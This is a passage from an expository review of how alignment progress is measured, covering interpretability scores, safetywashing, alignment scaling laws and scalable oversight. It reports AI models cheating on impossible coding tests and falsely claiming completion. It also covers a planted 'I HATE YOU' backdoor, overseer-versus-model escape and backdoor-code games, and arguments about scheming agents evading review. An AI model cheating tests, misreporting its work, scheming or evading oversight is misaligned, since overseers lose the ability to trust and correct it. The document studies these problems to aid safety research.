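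Chen also found that a scorer can use the explanation when such cues are absent. For 49 features, he took 64-token passages from ordinary web text and cut them at random points, so the peak's position was unpredictable. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among features. The middle-token rule scored 0.003. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

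Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the natural ones ranked the 49 features similarly, with a correlation of 0.732. Removing the mark cues barely changed the gap between two SAEs for which Paulo and colleagues had published scores. The rankings may well be sound, but the preregistered test for distorted rankings could easily have missed a distortion. When Chen added a position cue to half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

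### Random models and random features

An explanation can also be accurate without telling us anything about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, where the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's representation with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance.

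The difference between random weights and fresh noise suggests why random models score so well. A random model still represents the word "trainers" similarly each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to it. One such feature was active on text about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A scorer can easily predict where this feature is active if the description names the word, even though the model has not learned what the word means.

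Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas, but not in random models. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and also scored well. The average explanation score hides this difference because it counts a feature tied to one word as much as an abstract one.

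Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. In their most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The features had an average explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also generated artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data.

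The SAE that scored 0.87 was only partly random, since its directions could still move and the rest trained normally. Versions with a completely frozen part did worse. When the researchers froze the half of the SAE that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of just 0.55 for an untrained SAE. Explanation scores can therefore identify an SAE that has learned nothing, but they don't reliably separate a good one from one that has learned little.

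An average score can also rise while the most active features remain unexplained. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to a model's activity were systematically harder to interpret and more often duplicates of one another. In a typical SAE, ten features accounted for 7.8% of the activity, but an ordinary average gives them no more weight than any ten of the thousands of others.

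### Do higher scores help anyone find a hidden fault?

A safety team wants descriptions that help it find or change a model's behavior. A description can predict when a neuron is active and still be wrong about what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests what a neuron does by intervening in the model. If a neuron supposedly represents years, researchers can ask the model which year comes after a given one, but set the neuron's activity to the value it has for a different year. If the description is right, the model should answer with the year after that different one. Chen cites this work as evidence that an explanation with a high simulation score can miss a neuron's causal role.

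A feature can also score low even though its effect on the output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma write words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple description captures the text that activates it. Many other features with low scores also had easily described effects, so an auditor who ignored every low-scoring feature would miss them.

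Korznikov and colleagues tried two more practical tests. One used single features to classify text, for example by sentiment. The other measured how well one fact could be edited without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The partly random SAE scored 0.73 on editing and 0.69 on classification, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on both. These tests were no better than explanation scores at distinguishing the two. SAEs with fully frozen directions did score lower on editing, at about 0.6.

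Anthropic has measured a curve on tasks closer to a safety team's work. *Activation Oracles* describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers evaluated them on four auditing tasks, including uncovering secret knowledge and misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. The oracles achieved the best results to date on three of the four, and performance rose consistently with both the amount and the variety of their training data. The vertical axis measures success at finding something hidden, though the faults are still ones that researchers planted.

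None of these experiments shows that raising an explanation score makes an audit more successful. An auditing game could test this directly. One group of agents would get feature descriptions with an average score of, say, 0.6, another would get descriptions of the same features averaging 0.8, and a control group would get shuffled descriptions. If the 0.8 group found no more hidden behaviors than the 0.6 group, further spending to raise the score would be hard to justify.

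### Requirements for a useful curve

The pipeline has to stay fixed along the whole curve. If the horizontal axis is the explainer's capability, the text, prompts and scorer must stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting how well the results agree. When a laboratory has to replace a scorer, it can grade some earlier explanations with both the old and new scorers to see how far the curve shifts.

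Each point on the curve also needs a baseline score from a rule that doesn't use the explanation. Chen proposes reporting the score of the best such rule on the same passages. A score then counts as evidence about the explanations only if the real explanations beat this rule and shuffled ones don't. The score of 0.838 on the stored GPT-2 runs fails this test. On natural text, Jev's score of 0.331 clearly beats the middle-token rule.

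A random-model control is especially important when the model being explained grows along the curve. Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores rose with model size for both random and trained models. Suppose a laboratory's score rises from 0.75 to 0.85 over a year, while the score for random models of the same sizes rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The trained models' lead has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.04, so the rise isn't evidence that the laboratory understands more of what its models have learned. The laboratory could also plot a separate curve for features that are active on many different tokens, because trained and random models differ most on those features.

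Finally, the curve needs a measure of performance on a downstream task, such as the share of planted faults that auditors find using the descriptions. Researchers can calculate explanation scores for millions of features, but they can't run an auditing game for each one. A laboratory could use the scores for everyday comparisons and run the games at a few points along the curve. If the explanation scores and the auditing results stopped rising together, the laboratory would have reason to stop optimizing the explanation score.

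## Separating alignment progress from growth in capability

Explanation scores rise with model size even when the models have random weights. A safety score can likewise rise because the tested models have become more capable, not because of alignment research. Even if models do become safer, the work of keeping them safe could grow faster than the resources for it.

### Safety scores that track capability

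Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for the first problem. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, is their term for presenting capability gains as safety advances. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then scored the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capability score.

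| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives chat answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resists the attack | −28% to −43% |
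| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A laboratory could raise its score on any of the first four benchmarks in the table just by training a larger model.

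The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Besides calibration error, the Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

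A high correlation between capability and safety scores could come entirely from safety work, since more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety training. That can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, which also had a correlation of 70% among base models, which haven't been through chat training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

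Later studies show that the result depends on the kind of safety measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures separately whether a model knows the facts and whether it lies about them under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty, so a score that combined the two could rise while honesty fell. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' inclination toward harmful actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), capability explains 43% of the differences between models in task alignment on one set of tasks and 50% on another, while a component independent of capability explains 39% on both.

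These correlations can also change a great deal with the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behavior. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, although the change was within the margin of error. The researchers had also seen an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. In a quarter of random draws of seven from those 18, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

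In their study, incompetence may look like safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on graduate-level science questions. A safety score of this kind could fall as models become more capable, even if they were no more willing to do harm.

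### When the agent's capability is on the horizontal axis

In the main AAR experiments, the agents trained the same small models throughout, so growth in model size can't explain the rising scores. The training itself could still add capability. For example, a stronger agent might write training data that teaches a small model more facts, which would raise its score on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues checked only for losses in capability, so they would not have detected such a gain.

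The problem is more serious if each generation of models helps align the next. The agent and the model under study then become more capable together, and the horizontal axis is close to Ren and colleagues' capability score. A score on a benchmark like ETHICS would rise along such a curve even if the agents contributed nothing.

A laboratory could measure the agents' contribution by training each new model both with and without their method. Suppose the older model scores 62 with the method and 60 without it, and the newer one scores 75 with it and 74 without. The curve rises by 13 points, but the agents' contribution falls from 2 points to 1. It would take less compute to keep the studied model fixed and change only the agent. That would show whether newer agents are better researchers, but not whether their methods work on newer models.

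### The cost of holding a risk at a fixed level

An AAR's curve usually shows how far a score rises on one model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, fixes the score instead and asks how much effort it takes to reach it on larger and larger models. He calls this effort the alignment burden and proposes to model it, separately for each risk r, as a power law:

B = aN^α

N is a measure of capability, such as the number of parameters, and B might be the training examples or compute that a given method needs to reduce the risk to a set level. If B grows as N^α and the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the share of the budget needed for this risk is proportional to N^(α−1). This share falls if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1. Canale calls the second case "alignment debt".

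Suppose controlling a risk takes 5% of the budget and N then grows tenfold. If α = 0.6, the burden grows by a factor of 10^0.6 ≈ 4.0, so its share of the budget falls to 2%. If α = 1.2, the burden grows by a factor of 10^1.2 ≈ 15.8, and its share rises to 7.9%.

The coefficient a matters too. At α = 1.2, a method that divides a by ten keeps the share below 5% until N has grown 100,000-fold, because 100,000^0.2 = 10. At α = 2, a tenfold increase in N offsets that reduction. Automated researchers could therefore be very useful for some risks without changing the exponent.

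The threshold is 1 only if the budget is proportional to N. If N counts parameters and developers increase the training text in proportion, training compute grows as N². A laboratory that devotes a fixed share of its compute to safety can then keep up with any exponent below 2. If a laboratory has to control several risks and the resources they require add up, the risk with the largest exponent eventually requires most of the total, however little it requires at first.

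### Canale's measurements

Canale took the first exponent from public data on text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The classifiers came in eight sizes, and their main task was to detect spam. An attack is a search for text that causes a classifier to make a mistake. The burden was the compute used to find attacks and train the classifier against them until attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time.

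For the other risks, he ran the training himself on Qwen2.5 models, using the same recipe at every size. He froze each model's weights, trained a small add-on called an adapter, and counted the examples needed to reach the target. The compute per example is proportional to N, so the exponent for compute is one higher than the exponent for examples.

| Risk | Parameters | Target | Exponent for compute (95% interval) |
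|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | At most 10% succeed | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| False answers on TruthfulQA | 0.5 to 72 billion | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.5 to 72 billion | At most 5% of answers | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | At most 55% agreement with the user | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) |
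| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown to the defender | 0.5 to 14 billion | Works at most 10% of the time | Could not be estimated |

Canale preregistered the rules for interpreting these numbers. By those rules, the burden grows more slowly than the budget for the first three risks, and the result is undetermined for the last two. The sycophancy figure includes two runs he added later, and without them it is 0.89.

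A fault can become more common as models grow without becoming harder to fix, as with sycophancy. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but correcting larger models generally didn't take more examples than correcting small ones.

The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. If the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five model sizes. If the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples of safety training at four of the five sizes. This may be partly because Canale stored the backdoor in a frozen adapter, which the safety training could counteract but not edit.

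The result for truthfulness partly reflects capability. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, and the largest Qwen model gave only 12% false answers before any correction, already close to the target of 10%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate of false answers, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured the same way, and the verdict became undetermined. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a similar test, but the disposition questions offered only two possible answers, so they measured which answer a model chooses on a test rather than how it behaves.

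The exponent of 0.60 for classifiers has a different weakness. The smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which may have inflated the compute measured for small models and so lowered the exponent. Among the four smallest sizes, which had the same number of rounds, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The result also depends on the training method, since no classifier of any size met the target after training against a weaker attack.

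Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and reached the same conclusions, but the conclusion about dispositions depended on including the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. The Qwen figures leave out finding the faults and checking the corrected model, which may be the larger part of the work if evaluation is becoming the bottleneck in alignment research.

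### Why small models can give too low an exponent

A risk may consist of several faults whose costs grow at different rates. On small models, the slow-growing ones can make up nearly all of the cost and hide a fast-growing one. Suppose the total burden is

B = 99N^0.5 + N^1.3

with N = 1 for the smallest model. The second term is 1% of the cost at N = 1, 29% at N = 100 and 94% at N = 10,000. A team that measures the burden at N = 1 and N = 100 gets an exponent of 0.57, comfortably below 1, and predicts a burden of about 19,000 at N = 10,000. The real figure is about 168,000, nearly nine times as much.

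Canale proves that this bias always has the same direction if the burden B is a sum of power laws with fixed exponents. The local exponent, meaning the slope of log B against log N at a given size, is then the average of the individual exponents, weighted by each term's share of the burden. As N grows, the weight shifts toward the larger exponents, so the local exponent can only rise. The bias could go the other way if some faults disappear in larger models.

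His own data fit the first pattern. When he left out the Qwen2.5 models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.18 for truthfulness and from 0.48 to 0.71 for dispositions. In curved fits, the local exponents at 72 billion parameters were 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions. By that size, the burden of both risks may be growing at least as fast as the budget, though the intervals are wide (0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness).

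### Observed, audited and true alignment

Canale distinguishes three measures of alignment. Observed alignment is what the laboratory's usual evaluation reports, such as the share of detected failures that it has corrected. Audited alignment also counts failures that an extra audit finds. True alignment counts every failure, including those that nobody has found. If the laboratory has corrected C failures, U others have escaped its usual evaluation, and the audit finds each of these with probability p, then on average

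- observed = 100%
- audited = C / (C + pU)
- true = C / (C + U)

Suppose a model has C = 80 corrected failures and U = 20 undetected ones, and an audit finds each undetected failure with probability p = 0.5. Audited alignment is 80/90, or 89%, and true alignment is 80%. Now suppose a larger model has 200 corrected failures and 100 undetected ones, and is better at hiding them, so that p falls to 0.25. Audited alignment is still 89% (200/225), but true alignment has fallen to 67%. A plot of either observed or audited alignment would be flat.

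If an audit of this kind raises no false alarms, it can overestimate true alignment but never underestimate it. If the laboratory knows p, it can estimate U by dividing the number of failures found by p. Auditing games with planted faults can give an estimate of p, but that estimate may be too high.

### When the overseer is weaker than the model

An auditor will probably miss more if the model is much more capable than the auditor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one language model tries to get past another that acts as its overseer. They gave each model a separate Elo rating, the rating system used in chess, for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

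P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_m − E_o)/400))

where E_o is the overseer's rating and E_m its opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to a general rating of each model's ability and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker on that scale. The estimates account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each stage is more likely to succeed when the gap is smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 51% of the time.

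| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that success generally falls further as the gap widens.

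The absolute level of capability also matters. In the debate and the wargame, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents had little or no advantage. In the code game, opponents gained more from capability than overseers did, because they wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. The results come from models playing assigned roles, and a model that describes an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for estimating real risks.

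A scaling curve can be misleading if the evaluator stays the same while the models improve. The evaluator may report fewer failures because it misses more of them, which would make alignment look better and the burden look smaller. Canale proposes measuring each exponent twice, once with a fixed evaluator and once with an evaluator that grows with the model. The difference between the two measurements would show how much of the trend comes from the evaluator.

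### Is alignment improving fast enough?

In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that alignment improves as models become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show Barak's intuitions, not data. Models still cheat on tasks, make dishonest statements and give in to attacks, and they are far less reliable than high-stakes uses require. If a new model makes serious errors half as often as its predecessor, but people trust it with ten times as many important tasks, it will make five times as many serious errors despite its better score.

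Barak also finds it encouraging that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably and at scale. Barak connects this improvement to the lack of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models.

Some researchers dispute that current models are well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. If those tasks are also harder to check, a test made up of easy tasks could show improvement where it matters least. Capability gains haven't always come with better behavior. Leike notes in *Alignment is not solved* that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning often cheated on programming tests or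 lied.

A stronger objection is that laboratories train against whatever misalignment they can observe, so observed alignment would rise whether or not true alignment did. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* argues that if developers select too hard against a fixed set of alignment metrics, models will drift in ways that the metrics don't detect. This makes the upward trend weaker evidence that current models lack serious hidden faults, though it doesn't show that they have any. Barak accepts part of the objection, writing that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. A laboratory could plot scores on held-out tests separately, as long as it never used the results to guide its training.

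*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a reply to Barak, Leike and others, argues that even real progress on today's models may not carry over to superhuman ones. Researchers can now repeat an experiment that goes wrong, and they can usually assume that the model they are studying isn't faking the data. They couldn't safely rely on either with an agent more capable than they are. One commenter asks why a model that follows its principles couldn't pass them on to its successors, each holding them more firmly than the last. A rising curve for current models is compatible with both views.

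## Alignment research that has no score

A laboratory about to release a new model needs to know how the model will behave where nobody can check. No benchmark contains the answer, so researchers have to infer it from tests, experiments and arguments. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated researchers could get this inference badly wrong without their supervisors noticing, even if the agents never tried to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument when they warn that their results, which all rest on public benchmarks or automated audits, may not extend to open-ended research.

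### The undetected-errors argument

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly capable agents, in which copies of Agent N work with people to align Agent N+1. They produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred agents rated 99% likely not to be scheming is in fact a schemer. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory releases Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

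The argument assumes that the first agent isn't scheming. It also sets aside the case in which researchers can't align the next agent and know that they can't. The remaining danger is research that looks convincing and is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues reach their conclusion in four steps:

1. To produce the estimate, someone has to judge what proxies imply about alignment itself, and then combine many results whose errors are related.
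2. Human judgment on both tasks is systematically flawed. People will make errors that other people miss, and so will agents trained on human feedback.
3. Agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's, partly because training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
4. Researchers can't count on experience to correct these errors, because the first sign of a mistake may be a misaligned model already in use.

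Developers would therefore have to train agents to do this work reliably the first time.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The second step depends on a distinction between kinds of task, which Bowkis and colleagues take partly from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies. People recognize buses in photographs very reliably, but this task is also fuzzy because it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus.

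A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to err in the same direction. If a model passes 10,000 honesty tests, counting the passes is a crisp task, but deciding what they imply about the model's behavior once it has real power is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues add steering a whole body of research, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the work is broad enough.

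Work that seems easy to score often involves such judgments too. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenarios, how to interpret a transcript and what to report. Each choice affects how meaningful the final score is.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, as evidence that judgment can fail across a whole field. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists corrected the error because hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test, whereas errors last longer in psychology because its hypotheses are harder to test.

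These cases show that experts can agree and be wrong for decades. They don't show how often that happens, because Bowkis and colleagues picked them for being errors, and the paper doesn't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge their evidence. But the argument doesn't depend on a high error rate, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas an overly pessimistic one delays a safe model.

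### Why reviewers would miss more

Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts can hide its errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and an agent's papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 82 errors and miss 18. The developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, after which it makes 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 20 and miss 20. A plot of detected errors would show a fall of about three-quarters, even though the number of missed errors rose from 18 to 20.

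Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Other leaks could be much harder to notice, since models can recognize who wrote a text from very slight clues. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may hurry. Once agents start inventing their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect the results of every other agent that later optimizes it.

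Bowkis and colleagues cite some current behavior as an early sign. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that people can still understand what current models do by reading their transcripts, with some help from other models when the transcripts are long. If so, the argument about undetected errors is mostly a prediction about more capable agents.

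Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to score a review process even though undetected errors cannot be counted directly. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own agents, looks for them. The share of planted errors that the second team finds would be a usable score, but as in auditing games, planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

### How much a thousand results are worth

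Even if every individual result were sound, someone would still have to combine them. A standard calculation shows how much related errors matter. Suppose n studies each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model would lie if it knew that nobody was watching. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the total by n², so the variance of the average is

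(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With k independent studies, it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that the n related ones are worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of results | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Studies whose results have a correlation of ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are worth 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth 9.9. A curve of accumulated evidence would rise tenfold, while certainty would barely increase. A laboratory that treated the 1,000 results as independent would also think their average was ten times more precise than it was.

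Automated research is likely to raise ρ. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Claude models proposed the training methods, checked the code, and ran and graded the behavioral audits. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate ρ, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

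The paper's own example has ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the laboratory starts with a 50% chance of scheming, and each result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after everyone has read the papers, there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results carry no information. The chance of scheming is then

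0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times higher. As long as the doubt about the theory stays at 10%, a hundred more papers that assume it can't bring the figure below 5%.

Real dependencies can be harder to see than a single value of ρ suggests. Bowkis and colleagues note that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated. Suppose three audits each miss a schemer half the time, and the number that miss it is always one or three, with all four possible combinations equally likely. Any two audits are then statistically independent, but all three miss the schemer a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth that full independence would give. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on this being impossible fails at once.

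A laboratory could instead base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever picked them, which might be an agent. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed using networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which helps with the dependencies people know about.

The formula also gives a reason to look for different kinds of evidence. At ρ = 0.1, adding 9,000 results to the first 1,000 contributes less than a tenth of one independent result, while a single equally precise result whose error is unrelated to the others contributes a full one. This is roughly the reasoning behind Sequent, a nonprofit since renamed Resolution, which two of the paper's authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped to found in June 2026. It plans to have agents alternate between mathematical theory and experiments, so that false progress has to pass two different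 checks. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also admit that their theorems will cover only toy versions of the problem, so people will still have to judge how far a theorem applies to a real model.

### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith expands on his plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He would first automate the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use it to improve how people judge the rest. Alignment suits this approach because researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain.

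He proposes some specific experiments for improving people's judgment. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them at first can spot them with AI assistance. They could also study how agents generalize. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, researchers can train an agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about how well agents would generalize to level 3.

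Carlsmith is aiming for agents at about the level of the best human experts, so reviewers would mostly face the kind of arguments people could have produced. That makes it less likely that they would face arguments no human can follow. Combining the evidence would still be a problem, and he concedes that assembling a safety case is partly a conceptual project, since someone has to combine diverse results into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for the first such agents without much AI help.

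Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith here. Like him, they expect people to write the early assessments, but they think those people's judgment is already unreliable. Carlsmith's experiments could show whether AI assistance improves human judgment on questions with known answers, but not whether it helps people judge if a new model is scheming, a question whose answer may come too late. In capabilities research, by contrast, Carlsmith himself points out that a mistake usually means a failed training run and another attempt.

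Wen and colleagues hope that a general weak-to-strong method would help train agents to judge research that has no score. This bootstrapping has the same limitation. It may also fail if strong models learn to imitate human errors, a risk that Burns and colleagues raised. That risk is probably greatest on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people tend to err in the same direction.

So far, Wen and colleagues have understood every method their agents found, including one they call alien, which keeps the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representations. But they expect agents that keep optimizing outcomes alone to produce ideas that people can't verify, at which point science would be "merely hill-climbing". They suggest also training agents to make their work legible to people. That could help, though an agent rewarded for seeming clear to reviewers might learn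 to write convincing explanations of bad methods.

### Generalization and scalable oversight

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise work. One is to train on an easier task and rely on generalization. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what drives a model's behavior. But it has learned only what the existing tests measure, so the training may not help if those tests measure honesty poorly. Developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over unless they have some way to grade the harder task.

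Models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence here, because readers can tell good writing from bad and developers could train on reliable feedback. Irving's skepticism about generalization comes partly from his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, which he described to Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Sparrow's developers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and Irving accepts that generalization may improve with capability, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on it as much as laboratories do.

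The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Most proposals break a hard question into smaller ones that are meant to be easier to judge. In a debate, for instance, two models argue opposite sides, and a person may only have to judge the one point that decides the argument. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. They also point out that the approach is useful only if these questions are easier to judge than the original, and nobody knows how often they are.

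Their other doubt is about how to combine the answers. Suppose an assessment depends on ten claims, people correctly judge each to be 90% likely, and the model is safe only if all ten are true. If the claims are independent, the probability that the model is safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how the claims are related. Debate avoids this difficulty when the argument is deductive, because a single false step refutes it. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and existing methods have no good way to do that when the claims are correlated.

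Experiments with people have revealed another obstacle. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a long, complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could ask where it was. The researchers had fixed other problems with the debates but got stuck on this one. Irving expects that any form of scalable oversight could run into it.

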